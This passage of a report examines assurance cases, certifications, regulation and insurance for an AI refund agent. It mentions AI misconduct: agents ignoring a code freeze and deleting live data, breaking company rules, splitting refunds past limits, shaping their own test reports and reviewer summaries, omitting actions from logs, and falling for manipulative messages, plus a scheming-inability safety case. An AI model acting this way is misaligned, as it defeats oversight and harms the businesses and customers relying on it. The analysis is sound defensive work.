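| The agent is reliable on this work | The pilot, the clerk's catch rate on planted frauds, and the vendor's failure rate for similar customers | The clerk may have missed failures during the pilot |
| Software enforces the limits | Testers' attempts to get past the limits, and incidents in which agents had too much access | The agent could split a $600 refund into three payments of $200 |
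| The retailer detects serious failures and can reverse them | A 24-hour hold on payments, and a clerk's daily check of 50 random refunds | Most refunds leave the hold without anyone looking at them |
| The retailer tests the agent again after every change | The vendor's promise to give notice, and repeat runs on saved claims | The vendor may change the model without telling anyone |

The first sub-claim gives the failure rate, and the second restricts the agent to the kind of work the pilot covered. The third limits the damage if the first is wrong. The fourth is included because an update could make any of the others false.

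All of this evidence is informal, but the case depends on it. Each piece must now support a particular claim, which changes what the retailer needs to collect. For the first sub-claim, only pilot refunds of up to $200 count. If the clerk rejected 60 of 100 planted frauds, the true catch rate could be as low as 50%, so the retailer needs 9,000 such refunds without a recorded serious failure, or about five weeks' work. If it stopped after 9,000 clean refunds of all sizes, only about 7,200 would count, enough to support a serious failure rate of at most 1 in 1,200.

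The vendor's failure rate is weaker support, because the vendor's other customers give the agent different tools. Incident histories belong under the second sub-claim rather than the first, because they show which limits failed elsewhere but don't give a rate. Replit's code freeze was only an instruction to the model, and PocketOS's agent found a token that could delete live data. The retailer should therefore put its $200 limit in the payment software. It should also limit the total refunded per order, or the software will approve all three parts of a split refund.

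The third sub-claim is less reassuring than it sounds. The clerk checks 50 of about 267 refunds a day and catches 60% of the frauds among them, so the clerk has an 11% chance of catching each serious failure before the money goes out. On average, about nine happen before the clerk finds one, at a cost of about $37,000. The retailer should write that figure into the claim and decide whether it can afford the loss.

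A defeater can also show that the top claim might be false even if all the sub-claims are true. For example, the agent might disclose a customer's address to the wrong person while handling a $30 refund. Neither the spending limit nor the hold would prevent that, and a clerk who checks only payments wouldn't see it. The retailer can answer this defeater by removing the agent's access to addresses.

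### What a software limit can prove

Some sub-claims allow much stronger evidence than others. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) studied 456 recorded runs in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled telecom support for simulated customers. One rule forbids the agent from restoring a phone line once the records show that the line's contract has ended. This situation came up in 32 runs, and the agent broke the rule in 30 of them. The benchmark, which checks only outcomes, passed 22 of those 30 runs.

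Huang then replayed the runs through a gate, software that checks each action before it takes effect. The gate rejected all 30 restorations. The agent can't break the rule if every restoration goes through the gate and the gate receives the right records, which is a stronger claim than any pilot could support. But because Huang used recorded actions, the replay doesn't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

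The gate guarantees compliance with only one of the 20 rules, and Huang lists the overall risk of breaking company policy as "unaddressed". Following the rules also isn't enough. In one run, the agent checked a customer's data usage as required, said plenty was left, and then sold the customer more data anyway. Huang's methods together flagged 407 of the 456 runs, but Huang doesn't count the other 49 as compliant, because each method detects only the kinds of failure its designer had in mind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so a current model would probably break fewer rules, though the gate's guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

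### Evidence that the agent helps produce

Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent may write its own test reports. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents an assurance case built around this problem for RobotCorp, an invented company that wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a death, more than one injury or losses above $10 million.

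The agent also writes tests, comments and descriptions of its changes, and reviewers use these to judge its work. Barrett and colleagues give such material no weight unless an independent check confirms it, and they don't let the agent build or modify the tools that check its code. They also attach defeaters to these safeguards. One is that the agent's description of a change can steer a reviewer's attention even if the reviewer doesn't see its full explanation. Another is that the rule keeping the agent away from the safety case is only a policy so far, so a breach might go unnoticed.

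The team worked on the case for 12 weeks and listed 18 defeaters. It couldn't justify deploying the agent, so it changed the question to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. Most of the evidence for those controls is still marked "to be gathered". The exercise shows that writing a case can expose a bad decision early, but not that the controls would work.

The refund agent has less influence, but it writes the summary that the clerk reads. If its summaries make weak claims look strong, the clerk's approvals partly reflect how well the agent writes rather than how strong the claims are. Dykstra (2026) warns in *Accountable partial understanding* that plausible explanations can replace evidence, and recommends keeping the two separate. For example, the clerk could look at the carrier's record before reading the summary.

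*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that a tamper-evident log can still be incomplete. The retailer should therefore count refunds from the payment software's records, because the agent might leave some out of its own. The retailer also can't make up for weak evidence by collecting more of the same kind. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) cites results in which adding more agent-written tests did little to help agents fix software problems.

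### Reusable templates and simulated tests

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and designed assurance case templates so that organizations don't have to start each case from scratch. One template is for work with no agreed right answer, where the claim is that the AI does no worse than the existing process. They tried it on a pilot system for scoring bids for government contracts, in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic bids, the human and AI reviewers were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans. They conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

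That conclusion is too strong. If the percentages are shares of bids, the difference is less than half a bid. Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. A person still scored every bid, so the trial is hardly evidence about letting an AI decide alone.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose certifying agents by simulation before release. Their software generates test scenarios from a structured description of an industry's rules. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios gets a certificate marked "Approved", one that passes 80% to 95% needs a person's permission, and the software blocks agents that score lower. Any change to the agent's code or model, or to the rules, cancels the certificate.

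Tuan and Sanyal tested the scenario generator on 1,800 scenarios from finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. Its scenarios covered 48.3% of 125 legal requirements, against 33.1% for tests built around invented types of customer. Simply asking a language model for scenarios covered 41%, and the difference between that and the generator's result could be due to chance. The generator was no better at finding faults. In the main test, its scenarios caught 40% of the planted faults, while the three simpler methods caught 48% to 57%. Tuan and Sanyal want a certificate to require 95% coverage, about twice what the generator achieved.

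They also describe a trial at a real bank in Vietnam, where an agent screened new customers in shadow mode. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The simulation then flagged the setting. The account is brief and covers only one fault, but a short pilot could easily miss a fault of this kind.

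A simulation could test the refund agent on rare situations that the pilot didn't include. It couldn't replace the pilot, because an agent can fail one scenario in 20 and still be rated "Approved". Scenarios are probably harder than ordinary refunds, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a 95% pass rate doesn't support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,500.

### Authors who want the answer to be yes

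In 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, an inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible for the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork.

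A retailer could easily do the same. If a manager has already promised the savings from dropping the clerk's review, whoever writes the case will look for evidence that the agent is ready. A clean record is especially tempting to cite, as it was with the Nimrod.

Defeaters are meant to prevent this by making the people who write a case look for reasons to reject it. Writers can still list weak doubts and dismiss them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that this can inflate confidence, and recommends that writers record how serious each defeater is and why they dismissed it.

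Outside reviewers are a stronger remedy. DeepMind's case assumed that an AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives two counterexamples. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Neither involved stealth, and in both cases ordinary controls failed to stop a bad change. However, the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't establish whether it had used the case to decide on deployment.

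A retailer that cannot afford outside reviewers can at least ask its head of fraud to look for flaws in the assurance case, since that person has the most to lose if the agent turns out to be bad.

### Whether a case is worth its cost

Reviewers spent about four person-months just checking DeepMind's case after it was written. Suppose the retailer's case also takes four person-months, at $12,000 each, for a total of $48,000. Reviewing 8,000 refunds costs $16,000 a month. If the agent fails once in 10,000 refunds, dropping the review and keeping the daily check saves about $11,000 a month after subtracting the extra losses. These savings would cover the cost of the case in four or five months.

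A shop with 500 refunds a month spends only $1,000 on reviews, so the same case would take at least four years to pay off. The shop should keep the clerk, or write a one-page case for a much narrower job, such as refunds of up to $50 for lost parcels.

AI may also reduce the work of building a case. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes using language models to write defeaters and other software to judge them. It cites an earlier study that found AI-written assurance material "relatively good" but not good enough to certify critical systems without human help. A retailer could reasonably ask a model for 50 defeaters and have a person pick out the serious ones. Asking the model to write the whole case would bring back the problem of an AI producing the evidence for its own approval.

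### Numbers that look more exact than they are

Another objection is that an assurance case can make unjustified numbers look precise. Barrett and colleagues divide RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 20,000 for harm with human malice and 1 in 20,000 for harm without it, then divide the second part into 1 in 40,000 for scheming and 1 in 40,000 for mistakes. Nobody justified the original limit, which Barrett and colleagues list as a defeater of their own case. *Defeater Cards* likewise warns that people can manipulate measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigor.

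The objection holds for numbers that no available test could prove wrong. It doesn't apply to the refund agent's 1 in 1,500, because that figure comes from stated costs and a bad agent would very probably fail the five-week pilot. A claim that the agent exposes customers' bank details in fewer than one month in 1,000 would be false precision. A better claim is that the agent has no access to those details, which the retailer can check in an afternoon.

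Even a testable number can be stated with too much confidence. The reliability sub-claim depends on two estimates, the clerk's catch rate and the result of the pilot. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%, according to a rule in Huang. The retailer should therefore claim 90% confidence, not 95%.

### Cases that change while the agent runs

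Traditional cases depend on the system staying the same. Lee and colleagues note that engineers freeze aircraft software after certification, while a vendor can change a language model without its customers knowing. People also discover some of a model's abilities only after training. A case could therefore be out of date a week after the retailer approves it.

One reply is to tie the agent's permission to a specific version. In the RobotCorp case, any change to the model, the surrounding software or the permissions takes away the agent's right to add code to the product. Until it passes the tests again, it can only propose changes.

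Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes software that adjusts an agent's authority whenever the evidence for it changes. Authority can rise again when new evidence arrives, but never above a ceiling set by the people in charge. Shajari distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to current conditions. A pilot from March may still be a sound record of March but not apply to Christmas returns. For the refund agent, the rules might look like this:

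| What changes | The agent's limit without approval | When the limit returns to $200 |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | $0 | The new version passes on the saved claims and in a staged rollout |
| The daily check finds a serious failure | $50 | Staff find the cause and fix it |
| Christmas returns begin | $100 | The clerk has checked a large enough sample of them |
| The carrier's tracking data stops arriving | $0 for lost parcels | The data is back and staff have checked it |

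The agent's limit can also change between its decision and the payment. Suppose the agent issues a $180 refund in the morning and the payment goes into the 24-hour hold. At noon, the daily check finds a serious failure and the limit drops to $50. If the payment software relies on the morning's permission, it will still pay the $180. In Shajari's design, each permission carries a version number, and the software checks it again at the moment of payment, so the refund would go to the clerk instead.

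Shajari tested the design on a trading agent with a simulated broker. The software reduced and restored the agent's authority as intended and rejected out-of-date orders. Shajari says the results are evidence about one implementation in one field, not a general guarantee against harm. The tests also don't show whether the rules are sensible. The software can respond only to changes that someone thought to connect to the evidence.

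The retailer also needs somebody to check refunds when the limit drops. Checking 8,000 refunds a month takes about 133 hours. If the retailer has let the clerk go, it will have to delay customers' refunds or leave the limit at $200 despite the missing evidence. Under pressure from angry customers, it may well leave the limit alone. The case should therefore include a defeater about staffing, which the retailer can answer by keeping a clerk who still has the time and skill to take over the checks.

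## Standards, certificates and outside audits

A retailer that writes an assurance case for its own agent is judging its own decision. A certificate is a third party's statement that a product or organization meets a written standard, usually issued after an audit, in which outsiders examine records and controls. The retailer will mostly see certificates as badges on a vendor's website. Before relying on one, it should find out whether the third party examined the vendor's security, the vendor's management or the agent's behavior.

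### SOC 2: the vendor's controls

Pierce (2026), who performs SOC 2 examinations, writes in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance* that most companies selling online software are asked for a SOC 2 report during a sale. An independent accounting firm examines the vendor's controls, such as the rules on which employees can open customers' records. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. arc42's *SOC 2* explains that the result is an examination report, not a certificate, though vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". The retailer should ask for the report, because it may list controls that failed.

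Processing integrity, an optional category, seems the most relevant to a refund agent. The accounting firm Baker Tilly defines it as processing that is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized" to meet the company's objectives. The category still concerns controls, so an auditor might confirm that the software pays each approved refund once and in the right amount without checking whether the agent should have accepted the customer's photograph as evidence.

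A SOC 2 report is more useful for assessing the risk that every customer's bank details leak, which no pilot can test. The report doesn't estimate the probability of a leak, but it shows the retailer whether the vendor restricts access to the data.

The SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, with later revisions. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed an update that would extend them to cover model monitoring, prompt manipulation and the risks of automated decisions, as Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. The AICPA is accepting comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the update, the new criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027, though auditors may adopt them early.

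### ISO/IEC 42001: the vendor's management

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organization uses to govern its AI. According to the certifier NSF, it mainly covers leadership, planning, operation, performance evaluation and improvement, along with controls for areas such as bias and data governance. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as focusing on organizational practices and processes, unlike laws that target individual AI systems.

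A well-managed vendor can therefore hold this certificate and sell an agent that isn't good enough for the retailer. Suppose the vendor sets a target of one serious failure in 500 refunds, measures the rate every month and acts when the agent misses the target. An auditor would find a working process, even though the retailer's threshold is three times stricter. The certificate does suggest the vendor measures something, so the retailer can ask for the figures.

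A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. It bars certifiers from giving clients company-specific advice as a consultancy service, according to the Indian accreditation board NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). A certifier that designed a client's procedures would later have to judge its own work.

### AIUC-1: the agent's behavior

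AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for agents (Fortune, 2025). The standard has 51 requirements and 130 controls under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Half the controls are mandatory, and the others depend on what the agent does. These figures come from Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, written for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that is certified under AIUC-1.

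Many of the requirements address problems the refund agent could have. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists safeguards against exposing one customer's data to another, making tool calls outside the agent's job, and leaking personal data through logs. The company must also keep records of the agent's actions and have a written plan for made-up answers that cost customers a lot of money. Third parties must test the agent's tool calls at least every three months.

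The AIUC-1 audit process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1* (2026) by Schellman, the first firm to audit against the standard.

1. The company decides which agents to put forward, typically starting with the riskiest.
2. AIUC compares the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
3. AIUC works with the company to close them.
4. AIUC attacks the live system, looking for data leaks, unsafe tool calls, made-up answers and other failures.
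5. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, says an auditor also has to review an agent's live code, configuration and logs.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Tests of the agent required | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
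| SOC 2 | The vendor's controls over systems and data | None | A past date or period |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The vendor's management of AI | None | Three years, with yearly checks |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and its safeguards | Thousands of attacks, repeated quarterly | 12 months |

Buyers may soon see SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance offering for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines the two, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). A month later BlackLine, whose software runs companies' financial operations, said it was the first platform of its kind to earn AIUC-1 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). BlackLine's work is closer to paying refunds than a voice agent's is.

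### What the retailer would learn from AIUC-1

Suppose the vendor puts the refund agent through AIUC-1, passes, and gives the retailer the full report. The retailer would then know several things that 4,500 ordinary refunds could not have shown:

- how often the agent gives in to messages written to manipulate it
- whether it tries to use tools or read records outside its job when someone pushes it to
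- whether the live code and configuration contain the limits that the vendor promised
- who at the vendor is responsible after a serious failure, and what that person is supposed to do
- whether the agent still passes three months later.

The first item may be the most valuable. If ElevenLabs' tests were spread evenly across categories, each category had about 417. Suppose the refund agent falls for four of 417 manipulative messages, or about 1%. The retailer's threshold is 6.7 serious failures a month, so about 670 such messages a month would be enough to reach it. A pilot in which one request in 10,000 is an attack would include too few attacks to estimate that 1% rate. Even this estimate is optimistic, because fraudsters reuse the messages that work.

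The report would not give the agent's failure rate on normal claims, because the tests aren't a random sample of refund claims and many of them concern other risks, such as offensive language. An agent could resist every attack and still refund customers who never returned the goods. So even if the agent passed all 5,835 tests, the retailer couldn't use the rule of three to conclude that its failure rate on normal claims was below 1 in 1,945, and therefore under the threshold of 1 in 1,500. The retailer would still need the pilot, and the report wouldn't show how many failures its clerk catches.

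The report may also describe a slightly different agent from the one the buyer uses. The security specialist Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify and with which tools and data. If the vendor certified an agent that pays refunds to the original card, and the retailer then lets it issue gift cards, the audit won't have tested that ability. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and on harm to society, and he advises buyers to ask what testing was done for those controls.

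### Sharing the cost of testing

Certification makes the most sense when many buyers need the same test. Suppose it costs $100,000 to test an agent against a thorough set of attacks. A retailer paying for this alone would pay the equivalent of five months of the clerk's reviews, while a vendor with 250 customers could spread the cost across them at $400 each.

The saving is smaller if each customer sets up its agent differently. Limebear writes that companies building agents on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. One of them, the Italian property site Immobiliare.it, certified an agent in four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. ElevenLabs is advertising its platform, but the claim is plausible because many requirements concern the platform rather than the customer's configuration. For an agent that handles refunds,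 though, the remaining requirements could easily include the most important ones, such as payment limits and access to orders.

Certificates also make vendors somewhat easier to compare. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, now lets companies show an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*. The alliance also helped develop the standard, according to Sensiba, so the listing isn't a separate endorsement. A mark can help the retailer draw up a shortlist, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that barely passed from one that passed easily. Limebear says the process produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk. Those rates would be much more useful than the mark if the vendors had certified agents with similar tools.

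### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Under SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, the company being examined normally chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient one. This worry also exists outside AI. The Journal of Accountancy reports that accountants have warned that a push for high-volume SOC work, sold as "fast and easy", may reduce quality and objectivity.

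Lenient auditors make a certificate less informative, even when every good agent earns one. Suppose half the agents on the market are good, and all of those pass. If one in five bad agents also passes, a certified agent has an 83% chance of being good. If three in five bad agents pass, the chance falls to 63%, not much better than the 50% chance for an agent picked at random.

AIUC has further conflicts of interest because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps companies close gaps, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from giving clients the kind of help that AIUC gives. ElevenLabs contributes to the voice requirements that it is certified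 against. Its involvement may well make the requirements more realistic, but a company has little reason to suggest one that it would fail.

The auditor provides some separation. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor, never as a consultant. Its overview of the partnership lists "certification guidance" among its services, but that could just mean explaining the process. Zeltser reports a stronger reply from AIUC's founders, which is that AIUC also insures the agents and so loses money if it certifies bad ones. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC would pay. If another insurer bore most of the risk and AIUC earned a commission, AIUC would gain from each extra certificate and lose little from a bad one.

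The test results still have some value. A retailer can check them by asking for the failed tests as well as the pass rates, then repeating a few dozen attacks on its own copy of the agent. If its results are very different, it may have reason to doubt the assessor too. A management certificate is harder to check because the retailer can't rerun the vendor's internal processes.

### Certificates that outlast the model

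An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and vendors replace models more often than that. The quarterly tests help address this, as does the requirement that companies decide in advance which changes need formal review. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that AIUC also reviews the standard every quarter, which is much more often than ISO/IEC 42001 is reviewed but still leaves gaps between reviews.

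Suppose the vendor switches to a worse model the day after a quarterly test, and the new version fails seriously once in 500 refunds. Without a clerk, the agent would handle about 30,000 refunds before the next test, with 60 serious failures and a loss of $300,000. If the retailer checked 50 random refunds a day, it would find the first serious failure after about 17 days on average, by which time about 11 would have occurred, costing $57,000. The cheap daily check limits the loss more than the quarterly test here because it runs every day on the version in use.

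Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The retailer should also ask whether those results are for the model it is now running.

### Whether certified agents fail less

The best evidence for a certificate would be a lower rate of serious failure among the agents that hold it. The accounts by ElevenLabs, Schellman and CompliancePoint describe controls, tests and timetables, but none compares how certified and uncertified agents perform in use. All three companies sell certified products or related services, so they would benefit from publishing a favorable comparison. But AIUC-1 is new and rare failures take a long time to count, so there may not be enough data yet.

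Simply comparing the failure rates of certified and uncertified agents could still mislead. Suppose careful vendors' agents fail once in 10,000 refunds, careless vendors' agents fail once in 500, and only careful vendors apply for certification. Certified agents would fail one-twentieth as often as uncertified ones, even if certification had changed nothing about them. The retailer might not mind, because it could still use the certificate to find a good agent. But a vendor couldn't conclude that getting certified would improve its product, and the certificate would become a weaker signal once careless vendors started applying too.

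To separate the two effects, someone would have to record serious failures and completed tasks for the same agents before and after certification, and for similar agents that never applied. Until those records exist, the case for AIUC-1 rests on its tests, which at least examine the agent. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 are weaker evidence about an agent's behavior, because relying on them also assumes that well-run companies build reliable agents.

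### Government frameworks and who must follow them

SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 are voluntary unless a contract requires them. Governments have also written frameworks, which vary widely in legal force.

| Framework | Status in December 2026 | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Launched January 22, 2026 | Nobody, though existing law still applies |
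| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Announced February 17, 2026 | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, human oversight of high-risk systems | Law, but these duties start on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |

Singapore's framework is closest to the retailer's decision. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry presents it as guidance for organizations that deploy agents. It covers how to limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, set technical controls, and tell users what they need to know. Fintech News Singapore reports that the agency behind it also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable so far. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes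 that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents bought from someone else.

The American effort is at an earlier stage. NIST, the US government's standards institute, runs the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* to encourage industry-led technical standards and open protocols that let agents work together securely. NIST announced the initiative on February 17 (Werner, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems*). It does not offer a test that an agent can pass. NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary and has no certificate of its own.

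Only the EU AI Act imposes duties of human oversight, and only for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the vendor, must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that these people must catch. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider may assess its own compliance without an outside auditor.

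These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now apply to standalone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to let technical standards be ready first. The Act's general application date is still August 2, 2026, ComplexDiscovery notes, so the delay doesn't suspend the rest of the law.

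High-risk uses include analyzing CVs, evaluating exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Ordinary refunds are not on the Act's list. If the retailer also let the agent decide which customers may pay in installments, that could count as assessing their credit, and the oversight duties could then apply from December 2027. For refunds alone, none of the three frameworks sets a maximum failure rate or requires the retailer to keep its clerk.

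## Whether commercial thresholds follow safety or competition

Since none of these frameworks tells the retailer how often its agent may fail, the retailer chooses its own threshold. An optimist would argue that companies will choose well anyway:

1. Deployers bear the cost of their agents' failures.
2. Deployers can observe how often their agents fail.
3. Deployers can wait for a safer agent without losing their market.
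4. Therefore, deployers will let agents act alone only once the agents are safe enough.

On the opposing view, companies give agents autonomy when their competitors do, whether or not the agents are ready.

The optimist's argument is strong in the case of refunds. Fraud costs the retailer its own money, a failure rate of 1 in 1,500 is high enough to test for, and the company can afford $20,000 a month for reviews. Companies also gave most agents little autonomy in 2025, though no law required this, and Replit and Railway restricted what agents could do within days of a public incident.

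Economists who study product safety give a more general reason, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) summarize in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. If companies and customers both know how dangerous a product is, customers pay less for a dangerous one, and a company that harms people damages its reputation and loses some lawsuits. A company that expects to deal with the same customers for years should then spend about the right amount on safety. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, doubt that these conditions hold for AI.

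### Losses that fall on other people

An external loss is the part of a failure's harm that falls on people other than the deployer. Suppose the retailer mostly sells goods for independent sellers and bears 40% of the $5,000 loss when the agent pays a fraudster. The rest falls on the seller, the bank and the customer whose account the fraudster used.

The threshold formula, c / (d × L), divides the cost of a review by what the review saves. A retailer that counts only its own losses will use $2,000 for L, which loosens its threshold from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 600. If each review also delays the refund, and the delay costs $1 in lost business, c rises to $3 and the threshold loosens to 1 in 400.

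| What the retailer counts | c | L | Threshold | Failures a month at the threshold | Monthly loss to other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | $2 | $5,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 6.7 | Already counted |
| Its own 40% | $2 | $2,000 | 1 in 600 | 16.7 | $50,000 |
| Its own 40%, and lost business | $3 | $2,000 | 1 in 400 | 25 | $75,000 |

The retailer in the last row has correctly calculated what is best for itself, and it tolerates a failure rate from its agent almost four times as high as it would if it paid the full cost of every failure.

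Other people bear part of a very large loss even when the law puts all of it on the deployer. If losing $1 million would bankrupt the retailer, it can't cover a leak of bank details that causes $10 million in losses. The other $9 million falls on customers, banks and creditors. Askell and colleagues make the same point about AI companies, which may give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than the companies' total assets.

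### Courts and contracts

Courts can make companies pay for losses that their AI systems cause others. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

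A vendor may also be liable. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. The ruling didn't decide whether the software had discriminated.

Neither case involved an AI agent that moved money or deleted data, but after Moffatt's case a company would find it hard to argue that it isn't responsible for what its software tells customers. The bigger limit is that the injured person has to notice the harm, trace it to the company and think the money is worth the trouble. If one in ten of the people who share the other $3,000 loss recovers their part of it, the retailer's expected loss per failure rises from $2,000 to $2,300, and its threshold tightens only from 1 in 600 to 1 in 690.

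Contracts divide the remaining loss between the parties. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the retailer pays $30,000 a month, it could recover at most $360,000 from the vendor after a $10 million exposure. This cap keeps losses with the deployer, which the optimist's argument depends on, but it also gives the vendor less reason to prevent them. The retailer may use its own terms of sale to pass some of the loss on to sellers and customers.

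### Insurance in 2026

The effect of insurance on the threshold depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the retailer, which bears $2,000 of each failure, buys a policy that pays all but $500. If the premium stays the same however often the agent fails, the threshold loosens from 1 in 600 to 1 in 150. If the insurer raises the next premium by $1,500 for each failure it covered, the threshold returns to 1 in 600.

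An insurer can match its prices to failure rates only if it knows those rates. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers have little loss history for AI errors that repeat across many claims. Some are therefore excluding AI from coverage. Ordinary business policies used to cover AI losses by default because they didn't mention AI, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

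Jergler (2026) describes three AI exclusions in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes some violations of privacy. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work.

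General liability insurance pays for harm to other people, so these exclusions don't affect the retailer's own losses to fraud. But if a customer was hurt because the agent disclosed an address, a retailer with the broadest exclusion in its policy might have to pay the customer itself. That gives it a reason to prevent such failures, but only if it has read the policy. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, tells insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked.

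Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but that nobody will know how common they are until policies come up for renewal. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that the market is split and has no clear standard. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), the head of the insurance broker Marsh warns that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

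Cyber insurance has similar gaps. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording. They have to decide whether an agent that acts on its own counts as an attacker, and who is liable for what it does. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL already sell cover for specific AI risks, such as a model that performs worse than promised.

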